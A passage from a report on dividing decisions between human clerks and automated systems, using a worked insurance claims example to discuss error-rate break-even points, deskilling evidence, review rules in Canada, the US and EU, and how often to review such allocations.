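If the system's error rate falls from 5% to 4% while the clerks' stays at 3%, the gap between them halves and the break-even point doubles, from $550 to $1,100. The same happens if the clerks' error rate rises to 4% while the system's stays at 5%, because the formula uses only the difference between the two rates. In either case, the system becomes the cheaper way to decide a $1,000 claim.

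The insurer is much worse off if the clerks have lost practice than if the system has improved. Settling a $1,000 claim originally cost $42 with a clerk. If the system improves, using it lowers the cost to $41. If the clerks lose practice instead, the cost with a clerk rises to $52, and switching to the system lowers it only to $51.

The remedy also depends on the cause. If the system has improved, raising the limit may be right. If the clerks are out of practice, training might restore their 3% error rate and the $550 break-even point. Raising the limit would instead take still more claims away from them, which could raise their error rate and so justify more automation, even though the figures are correct at every step. If the error rate rose to 4.5%, the break-even point would double again to $2,200, and at 5% the cost rule would set no limit.

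To tell which of the two happened, a reviewer therefore needs both error rates and larger samples than the 1,000 claims behind the register entry. With two samples of that size, the margin of error on a fall from 5% to 4% is about 1.8 percentage points, so chance alone could explain the change.

Lost practice has the same effect above the limit, where clerks check the system's recommendations. If their catch rate falls from 40% to 20%, the break-even point also doubles to $1,100. A better system has less effect there. If the error rate is 4% and the catch rate stays at 40%, the break-even point is $11/(0.4 × 0.04), or about $690. It would reach $1,100 only if the catch rate fell to 25%, which might happen if the system stopped making obvious mistakes and made only subtle ones.

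### How fast systems improve

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, keeps a running record called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which measures progress by the length of the tasks these systems can complete. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to each system's successes and failures to find its 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the system should succeed half the time.

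METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025. It puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) later put the doubling time at about four months for the horizon at 80% reliability. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between yearly reviews. With a doubling time of 89 days, it would grow about seventeenfold, and with one of seven months, roughly the pace from 2019 to 2025, just over threefold.

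The recent figures are uncertain. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. *Time Horizon 1.1* had already raised the number of tasks longer than eight hours from 14 to 31, but according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even the larger set was nearly too easy for the best systems.

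A longer horizon doesn't by itself justify raising the $500 limit. The insurer's system stays the same until someone updates or replaces it, however quickly other models improve. Claims are also short tasks, since a clerk handles one for $12. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so by the same reasoning the desk's work is a short task done 100,000 times. The insurer needs to know how often the system fails at that task, and a 50% success rate would be ruinous. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure it accurately.

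Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear criteria that a computer can score. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole. The people METR timed knew little of the background to each task, so they were more like new recruits than clerks who have worked with the same policies for ten years.

Horizons also vary between fields, and METR expects the range across all economically valuable work to cover several orders of magnitude. Even within one field, a horizon is an average. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An insurer would need to know which of these groups its claims resembled. The pace of improvement is a good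 reason for the insurer to test systems on its own claims again, but only that test can show whether the 5% has become 4%.

### Skills that people stop using

Concern about lost skill predates modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process plants and flight decks, observes that automation often leaves people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But physical skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge more efficiently when they use it often. After years of monitoring, a once-experienced operator may therefore be out of practice when he has to take over. By then something has probably gone wrong, and the process takes more skill than usual to control.

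Bainbridge also reports a concern that later generations of operators will lack the skills that former manual operators bring to an automated plant, because they will have had no chance to learn them. On the claims desk, the older clerks may have learned the policies by handling the small claims that the system now settles. A clerk who joined last year has seen only claims of $500 or more, each with a recommendation attached. The desk's average error rate could stay at 3% until the older clerks retire and then rise quickly.

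Lost skill also weakens the fallback. If the insurer withdrew the system, 5,000 small claims a month would return to clerks, who would get 150 wrong at an error rate of 3% and 200 at 4%. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that is impractical. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene.

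Recent experiments support part of her argument. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave online volunteers a series of fraction problems, which some could solve with help from GPT-5. They removed the assistant without warning before the last three problems. People who had lost the assistant solved 57% of these, against 74% in the control group. The way the researchers excluded weak participants may have exaggerated this gap, so they ran a second experiment that began with a test of ability. This time the assisted group solved 71% and the control group 77%.

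In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. This suggests that how people use help matters, but the volunteers chose how to use it, so the difference may have other causes.

*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of such research, describes an experiment on almost a thousand high-school pupils. Those who could use a GPT-4 tutor freely got practice grades 48% higher than a control group's, but their exam results were 17% lower once the tutor was removed. In a randomised study of 52 software developers learning a new programming library, those with AI assistance scored about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. These people were learning something new, so the results apply better to a recruit on the claims desk than to an experienced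 clerk. According to the review, there is also little evidence on how long such effects last, and a drop immediately after people lose assistance may reflect motivation or adjustment.

Assisted work can also hide the problem. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people who had asked for AI help in a logic-puzzle experiment did worse once it was gone, and that predictions based on their assisted performance overestimated how well they would do alone. An insurer therefore can't reliably estimate how well its clerks would decide alone from their results with the system's recommendations.

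### Evidence from colonoscopy

The best-known evidence on experienced professionals comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies. Some use software that marks possible polyps on screen during the examination. A common measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced AI software, they used it only on some days, so the doctors still did some examinations unaided. The researchers compared these with unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4%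 (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained significant after they adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The detection rate was 25.3% with the software on. A reviewer who looked only at the later period would credit the software with a gain of 2.9 percentage points, although the doctors had found adenomas more often before the software was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in this way, because the doctors in the comparison group were already used to it.

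The study can't establish that the software caused the drop, because other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced lesions fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

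Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the result as "skill reallocation" in a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In their view, when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and focus on other parts. They consider this unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń and his co-authors describe their own study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

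A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with detection software. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, that final rate was not significantly different from the starting rate.

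Both studies may be right. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who no longer had the software, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so the effect may be temporary. The Norwegian result also does not rule out a loss. Its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a drop from 28.3% to about 23%. Some of the less experienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase, and they had gained many months of experience by then, which could have concealed a loss.

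The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes another study with no decline, in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at a single centre for three years. Doctors who already detected adenomas in at least 25% of examinations improved even without the software, while the others stayed much the same. The research team included developers of the software, and as in Norway, the doctors may have improved simply through experience.

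The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether AI makes experienced people lose skill, or how quickly they might regain it. An insurer shouldn't assume either that its clerks' error rate has risen from 3% to 4% or that it hasn't.

### Keeping authority with people to preserve their effort

People may also stop making an effort while they still have the skill. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that can give a decision either to a person or to an AI system. The AI's choices serve the organisation's interests better, but the organisation may also need the person to work at learning what each option is worth. When it needs that effort, it is more likely to leave authority with the person.

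An invented calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the insurer receives some unusual claims, on which the best decision is worth $100. The system finds it for 80% of them and has no answer for the rest. A clerk who studies a claim successfully reaches a decision worth $95, because her interests differ slightly from the insurer's. If clerks have authority, they succeed on 90% of claims and otherwise accept the system's answer where it has one. The average value of a claim is then

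0.9 × $95 + 0.1 × 0.8 × $100 = $93.50.

If the system has authority, clerks decide only the fifth of claims that it can't answer. With the same 90% success rate, the average would be

0.8 × $100 + 0.2 × 0.9 × $95 = $97.10.

Giving the system authority appears better as long as the clerks keep up with the subject, but they may stop doing so if their work matters for only one claim in five. If their success rate falls to 30%, the average drops to $85.70, and the insurer does better to leave authority with the clerks. This can change as the system improves. If the system could answer 95% of the claims, giving it authority would be worth $96.43 even if the clerks still succeeded only 30% of the time, compared with $95.00 with the clerks in charge.

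Athey and colleagues also conclude that an organisation that wants to preserve people's effort may invest less in making its AI reliable, or may adopt a biased one. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), where Athey is a professor, compares the danger of relying on AI to that of falling asleep at the wheel.

The argument depends on whether authority motivates people. If clerks with long queues approve whatever the system recommends, the insurer may give up the benefits of letting the system decide and get no effort in return. Better pay or regular tests might also preserve effort at a lower cost. An insurer that keeps a decision with people to motivate them should record that reason in the register, so that reviewers know to check whether the clerks still study the claims.

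### Operators who took control back

Bainbridge describes an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual, taking decisions back from the machine. She uses the case to show how much skill matters to workers. Operators who keep up their skills know that they can take over if necessary. Without those skills, Bainbridge writes, the job is "very boring but very responsible", with no opportunity to acquire or maintain the abilities that the responsibility requires. Workers in such a job can also lose status, at the plant and outside it.

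The operators had no approval for the change, so it was a case of drift. It shows that a machine's authority can shrink even when its performance hasn't declined and management still wants it to decide. It doesn't show that the operators were right, because Bainbridge doesn't name the plant or report whether it ran better or worse under manual control. The managers enforced the official allocation by staying up at night, but their presence didn't give the operators practice. Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual control in each shift, which would have given them practice with management's consent.

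## Which reviews existing rules require

The insurer in the example reviews its allocation voluntarily, but laws, regulators or official policies often require banks, trading firms and government departments to review their automated systems. Most of these rules concern whether a system works or what risks it creates. Few require an organisation to reconsider whether a person or the system should make a decision.

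Two changes at the claims desk illustrate the difference. In the first, the insurer raises the delegation limit from $500 to $1,000, so the system settles claims that it used to pass to clerks. In the second, the limit stays the same, but the clerks fall behind and stop opening files. Neither change alters the software, so a test of its accuracy would not detect either one. Most of the rules below wouldn't bind an insurer, but applying them to the desk shows which changes they would catch.

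### Canada's directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Canada Revenue Agency and the armed forces are exempt. The directive covers administrative decisions, meaning those that can affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. It applies even when a system only gives a score or a summary to an officer who makes the final decision. It covers systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020 and older ones that they significantly modify.

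Departments must first work out how much harm a system could do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for precautions may deduct 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the system's impact level. The four levels begin at 0%, 26%, 51% and 76%.

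A system's level determines what people must do. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system at Level I or II may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, and the process must include specific points for human intervention. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft for that amendment, kept the division between Levels II and III. It also allowed people to override the system at every level and, at Levels III and IV, required them to check its output for accuracy and appropriateness.

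A department near that line can reduce the required human role by taking more precautions. If its answers earn 90 risk points, or 53%, the system is at Level III and an official must make every final decision. If the department also earns 62 points for precautions, its risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II, where the system may decide alone. The reduction may be reasonable, since good precautions make harm less likely. But the score combines risks and precautions without comparing the system's error rate with the official's. The insurer made that kind of comparison when it set its $500 limit.

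In 2021 the Government of Canada required departments to update the assessment only when a system's functionality or scope changed. Departments must now also review, approve and update it on a schedule. The Secretariat lets them choose the interval but suggests more frequent reviews for systems that handle many cases, affect many people, operate in a fast-changing environment or have an impact level of III or IV. A system's impact level can change only through a new assessment.

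Raising the claims desk's limit would probably require a new assessment, because the system would decide cases on which it had previously only advised, though the government's guide doesn't give this example. The guide lists better analytical capabilities, a new group of clients and use for a different service as changes that matter, and it excludes routine maintenance and security patches. If the clerks stopped opening files, neither the system's functionality nor its scope would change, so only a scheduled review could catch the problem, and only if the reviewer looked at what the clerks did. The 2024 draft made this easier by requiring departments to record human overrides and use them to identify problems.

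The assessment also covers the reasons for automating a decision. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies of the Secretariat's staff found that the questionnaire had questions about motives such as lower costs, but none about why automation was necessary to meet users' needs. They noted that departments had sometimes adopted AI because it was popular, without a clear need for it. The government added questions about this in 2023, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. A department that updates its whole assessment must therefore revisit its reasons for using a machine. The questions don't require it to justify using an official where the directive would let the system decide alone.

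### How often Canada reviews the directive itself

The government also has to review the directive, originally every six months. Bitar and colleagues considered this too frequent. Few departments had used the directive yet, and they had published only five impact assessments, so there was little experience to learn from. Frequent changes also made it harder for departments and the public to plan. The amendments from the first review took more than 18 months to finalise, by which time the use of AI in government had changed considerably. The team responsible for the directive was almost always working on a review, sometimes two, and had less time to help departments apply the directive.

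The report recommended a review every two years, with a power for the government's chief information officer to request one sooner. The government adopted both changes in 2023. The report gives the views of its staff authors, not an official government position, but its account of the delays is first-hand. Reviews had already been less frequent than the rule required. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) dates the first three to 2020–21, 2021–22 and 2022–23.

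These reviews matter for decision rights because a department can't decide for itself that a Level III system no longer needs a person to make the final decision. It has to reassess the system and find that it belongs at a lower level, ask for an exception, or wait for the government to change the directive.

### American banks

American bank supervisors used to set a minimum interval for reviewing models. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, covered the models that banks use for tasks such as estimating loan losses. Banks were to review each model "at least annually but more frequently if warranted" and determine whether it was working as intended and whether their existing validation tests were sufficient.

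A yearly review did not require repeating every test, because the reviewer could confirm that the earlier ones were still adequate. Some banks may have found this unclear. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, cites the agency's earlier clarification that small community banks did not have to validate models annually.

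On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It has no minimum interval for validation. The timing and frequency depend on the model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, the limits of the data and other practical constraints. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

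SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are new and changing quickly. It also excludes simple rule-based software. If a large bank owned the claims desk, the guidance would cover a statistical model that estimated repair costs, but not a fixed table of payments or a generative model that read the customer's letter and proposed a settlement. The bank would have to choose its own controls for the generative model, although its mistakes might be the hardest of the three to predict. When the agencies issued the guidance, they also announced plans to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

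Where SR 26-2 applies, it would probably cover the higher limit. It recommends considering further analysis and reviewing existing controls when a bank extends a model's use beyond its original application. A change from advising on $800 claims to settling them arguably fits that description, even though the calculation is the same.

The guidance is less useful if the clerks stop opening files. It treats misuse of an accurate model as a source of risk, and misuse could include careless approval. But the monitoring it describes mainly checks whether the model performs as expected. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by independent experts with enough influence to bring about change, but this too concerns the model's risks. A bank could therefore follow the guidance without ever measuring how many errors its clerks correct.

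### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, imposes duties on companies that supply high-risk AI systems and on organisations that use them. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and pricing life or health insurance. The Act does not list settling claims for car repairs as a high-risk use.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the system operates. Article 72 requires suppliers to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime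 to check that it still complies with the Act. None of these articles sets an interval at which an organisation must reconsider how decisions are divided between people and the system.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

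Article 27 comes closer to requiring a review of the allocation. Public bodies and some private organisations, including those that use AI to price life and health insurance, must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe how people will oversee the system, and the organisation must update any part it considers out of date. If this rule applied to the claims desk, the insurer would have to update its assessment once it noticed that clerks had stopped opening files. But the duty would not help the insurer notice this, and the insurer could comply by correcting the description without changing what the clerks did.

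Article 9 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, made under the financial markets law MiFID II, requires investment firms that use algorithms to trade to carry out a self-assessment every year. The firm must review and validate its trading systems, algorithms and strategies, as well as its "governance, accountability and approval framework" and its arrangements for keeping the business running if something fails. Its risk managers write a report, its internal auditors (if it has any) examine the report, and senior managers approve it. The firm must correct any problems it finds.

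An approval framework includes rules on who may approve a new algorithm or a change to an existing one, so this review covers some decision rights directly. But a firm can confirm that the right person approved each algorithm without considering whether a trader should make some of the algorithm's decisions. In a similar review of the claims desk, reviewers would check who had authorised raising the limit from $500 to $1,000, but they might not consider whether $1,000 was the right limit. They would find the unopened files only if they compared the clerks' written duties with what the clerks actually did.

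### NIST and US federal agencies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Under item GOVERN 1.5, organisations plan monitoring and periodic reviews of their risk management, and decide how often to hold them. Under GOVERN 3.2, they adopt policies that define the different roles and responsibilities of people who work with AI systems or oversee them.

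An insurer that followed both items would have a written division of roles and a schedule of reviews. The reviews would be a natural way to check the division of roles, but neither item specifically requires this. The framework is also unlikely to change soon in a way that would add this requirement. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a revision that removes references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, none of which concerns how people and machines share decisions. NIST had previously planned a wider formal review by 2028.

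Federal agencies have firmer duties under memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for high-impact AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. These practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring with periodic human review, and suitable human oversight. Agencies had a year to document how they were applying them. The impact assessment must include a schedule for reassessment, but the memorandum doesn't set a common interval. The policy it replaced, M-24-10, required a human review at least once a year and after significant changes. As in banking, the government removed a fixed minimum and left more to the organisation's judgement.

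M-25-21 would require an agency that processes claims to ensure that oversight was suitable for the use, so the agency could hardly defend oversight by clerks who never opened the files. But the monitoring it requires is meant to detect harm and changes in the system or its context. An agency could report a stable error rate for years without considering whether the system should decide more or fewer cases.

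### How far the rules cover the allocation

| Rule | Interval | Closest it comes to a review of who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | The department's own schedule, and after changes in functionality or scope | A new impact level can add or remove the need for a human decision |
| SR 26-2 | Varies with the model | A review of controls when a bank extends a model's use |
| EU AI Act | Monitoring throughout the system's life | Some users must update their description of human oversight |
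| MiFID II self-assessment | Yearly | Validation of the framework for governance and approval |
| NIST framework | The organisation chooses | Policies that define people's roles |
| OMB M-25-21 | Periodic, on a schedule the agency sets | Oversight must suit a high-impact use |

None of these six rules requires an organisation to compare people with the machine at each review and then decide anew who should make the decisions. Canada's directive has the most direct effect, because a change in the risk score can move the final decision from a person to a system or back. The MiFID II self-assessment is the only one with a fixed yearly interval, and it covers the approval of algorithms more clearly than the division of trading decisions between people and algorithms.

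The rules also generally set a minimum level of human involvement or warn against having too little, but they rarely require an organisation that keeps a clerk where the law doesn't require one to show that she improves anything. If the claims system's error rate fell below the clerks' 3%, no rule in the table would require the insurer to check whether customers with $700 claims would be better off without the clerk's review. Legislators may have good reasons for this, since a machine can repeat one mistake thousands of times. But an insurer that reviews only what the rules require could keep a useless check for years.

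### Should the law require a person's approval?

Some laws require a person to approve certain decisions, while others require effective oversight and let the organisation choose its form. The AI Act does both. Article 26 generally lets organisations arrange their own staff and resources for oversight. But for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

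An inspector can check whether a mandatory approval step exists, and a manager under pressure to cut costs can't quietly remove it. The requirement also lets legislators keep a decision with people for reasons other than accuracy, such as the dignity of those affected.

The main objection is that the law can require an approval but not the attention that makes it useful. Bitar and colleagues warn that automation bias, a tendency to treat a machine's output as objective, can interfere with the human decisions that Canada requires at Levels III and IV. The law firm DLA Piper makes a similar point about high-volume work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people often cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, so the requirement can make a faulty system seem acceptable. He proposes that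 agencies instead justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm.

A requirement could make matters worse at the claims desk. Suppose a new law made clerks approve all 100,000 claims instead of the 40,000 they approve now. If the insurer hired enough clerks to keep the catch rate at an assumed 40%, they would correct 1,200 of the 3,000 errors on small claims. The extra handling would cost $660,000 a year ($11 × 60,000), or $550 per correction, on claims worth less than $500 each.

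If the insurer hired no more clerks, each clerk would have 2.5 times as many claims, and the catch rate might fall in proportion, from 40% to 16%. The desk would then correct 800 of the 5,000 errors, the same number as before the law. But only 320 of those corrections would be on larger claims, down from 800, and the other 480 would be on small ones. Customers would therefore lose more money even though the insurer complied fully with the law.

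Leaving the form of oversight open avoids this problem but makes the duty harder to enforce. A checklist by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high and accepts lighter arrangements where it is lower. An insurer could reasonably use this to justify sampling small claims and checking all large ones. But it could also call a weak arrangement proportionate, and an inspector would need evidence to prove otherwise.

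Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it permits such decisions because a contract requires them or the person consents, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention and contest the result. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* describes the human involvement that the GDPR requires as substantive participation, so a clerk's signature alone shouldn't exempt a decision from Article 22. This standard is loosely defined, and a regulator applying it has to find out what the clerk actually did. DLA Piper recommends recording and analysing overrides, which would give the regulator some initial evidence.

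The choice between the two approaches depends partly on why legislators want a person involved. If they want fewer errors, a fixed approval step is hard to defend without evidence that people catch errors, and the rule should allow the step to change as that evidence changes. If they want customers to have a hearing, the law could give customers a right to speak to a person who can reverse the decision, without requiring a clerk to approve 60,000 small claims that hardly anybody disputes. A compulsory check before the decision makes more sense when an appeal would come too late, as when a false biometric match could lead to an arrest.

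## Choosing review dates, triggers and expiry dates

Most of the rules above leave the timing of reviews to the organisation, so the insurer must decide when to reconsider the $500 limit. It can set review dates in advance, or wait for a trigger, which is an event or measured value that starts a review before its scheduled date. It can also give the system's authority an expiry date, or adjust that authority continuously as results come in.

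Fixed review dates and triggers can each miss changes that matter. Suppose reviews fall on 1 January and 1 July, and on 10 January the supplier installs a new model that doubles the system's error rate to 10%. The system then makes about 250 extra mistakes a month on small claims, or some 1,400 before the July review. A trigger for new models would start a review the same day. But triggers work only for changes that somebody has foreseen and is watching for. If the clerks gradually open fewer files, there may be no event to set off a trigger, and a scheduled review is the insurer's best chance of finding out.

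Managers can also postpone a review or ignore a trigger while the system keeps making decisions. An expiry date ends the system's authority unless someone renews it, but that person can renew it without thinking hard. Continuous adjustment could respond to the new model within days, but nobody may ever be required to decide whether the system should keep its authority.

For these reasons, organisations do better to combine the methods, using review dates for slow changes, triggers for sudden ones and expiry dates in case reviews are neglected. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which applies lessons from aviation certification to AI, recommends that a governance document state which events end its validity, how long it can remain valid without a new check, and who must start that check. It argues that no current AI governance document does all of this, so they stay valid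 indefinitely by default. The insurer's full register entry has an expiry date but no triggers.

### The interval between reviews

Reviewing too often wastes money on reviews, and reviewing too rarely leaves a bad allocation in place. To balance the two, let *C* be the cost of one review and *a* the rate at which the yearly loss from a wrong allocation grows. If each review puts the allocation right, the loss starts again from zero and after *t* years runs at *a* × *t* dollars a year. Over an interval of *T* years it adds up to *aT*²/2. Adding the cost of the review and dividing by *T* gives the average yearly cost:

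*C*/*T* + *aT*/2

A longer interval shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −*C*/*T*² + *a*/2, is zero, which gives

*T* = √(2*C*/*a*).

Stock managers use the same arithmetic to balance the cost of placing orders against the cost of storing goods.

Suppose a review of the claims desk costs $20,000, an error on a larger claim costs $1,000 on average, and the share of these errors that clerks catch falls by 8 percentage points a year as they stop opening files. The system gets 2,000 larger claims wrong each year, so after one year the clerks are missing 160 more errors a year than before, at an added cost of $160,000 a year. With *C* = $20,000 and *a* = $160,000 a year per year, *T* is √0.25 years, or six months.

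| Interval | Reviews, per year | Average loss, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $80,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| 6 months | $40,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| 12 months | $20,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| 24 months | $10,000 | $160,000 | $170,000 |

If the catch rate fell four times as fast, *a* would be $640,000 and the best review interval would be three months. The value of *a* would also be higher where AI systems are improving quickly, because leaving work with people then becomes more expensive each month.

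A rough estimate of *a* is enough. Halving or doubling the best interval raises the total cost by only a quarter. Because the best interval depends on the square root of *a*, the estimate has to be wrong by a factor of four to cause an error that large. The insurer can start with a guess and improve it by comparing what it measures at successive reviews.

How the loss grows over time also has little effect on the best review interval. When the break-even point moves slowly away from the $500 limit, few claims are on the wrong side of the limit at first, and each costs little, so the loss grows roughly with the square of the time since the last review. If the loss still reached an annual rate of $160,000 after one year, the best interval would be about seven months.

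Making reviews cheaper has a larger effect. If the insurer could check the most important figures for $5,000, it should do so every three months, and the average yearly cost would fall from $80,000 to $40,000.

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, derives a different interval, the average time until quality falls below an acceptable minimum. His model takes the gap between present and minimum quality, subtracts an allowance for the complexity of the work, and divides the result by the speed at which quality declines. On larger claims, the desk now gets 97% of outcomes right after the clerks' corrections. If the catch rate falls by 8 points a year, that figure falls by 0.4 points a year. If the insurer requires 96.5% and ignores complexity, the 0.5-point gap closes in 15 months.

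This figure is better as an outer limit than as a review date. The table shows that the insurer would already have lost a good deal of money by then. Quality also fluctuates at random in Azevedo's model, so in more than half of cases it falls below the minimum before the average time has passed.

### Rare, severe harm

The interval formula fails when the harm is rare and severe, because it uses only the average loss. Suppose a fault could make the system refuse thousands of valid claims after a flood, costing the insurer $50 million. If the yearly chance of this rises by 0.1 percentage points each year, it adds only $50,000 to *a*. The formula's best interval shrinks from six months to a little over five, even though the event could ruin the company.

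Past results give little warning of such an event. If its yearly chance is one in a thousand, there is a 99% chance that it will not happen in ten years. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for authorising AI systems, shows how much testing it takes to rule out even fairly common failures. When 60 tests produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be almost 6%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, a tester would need 2,995 trials without a failure.

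Srivastava bases the timing on how serious the harm could be without safeguards. When the possible harm is serious, an authorisation lasts at most 90 days if the safeguards are unproven, the evidence is out of date or people might notice the harm too late, and up to 180 days if the safeguards and evidence are sound. Authorisations for most lesser risks last up to a year. He calls these periods illustrative defaults, and nobody has tested whether they prevent harm.

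A shorter interval can't solve the problem alone, because a system can wrongly refuse thousands of claims in a week, long before a 90-day authorisation runs out. The insurer also needs a safeguard that works immediately, such as a daily cap on refusals.

### Projecting when an approval will stop being justified

An organisation can also set a review date by forecasting when its reasons for an allocation will no longer hold. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) presents a protocol for deciding whether to automate a role, developed at the bank Santander's AI lab. The expected net benefit of automation must first be at least 15%. The role then receives scores from 0 to 1 for four risks: losing expert knowledge, becoming less resilient, getting into trouble with regulators and damaging trust. A score of 0.70 or more on any risk, or a weighted average of 0.60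 or more, rules out full automation.

The researchers estimate how long an approval will hold by projecting each score forward at a constant yearly rate. By default, regulatory risk rises by 0.05 a year, risk to knowledge rises by 0.03, risk to resilience falls by 0.02, and risk to trust stays the same. If the projected scores would change the decision, the role receives a conditional approval with a compulsory re-evaluation date.

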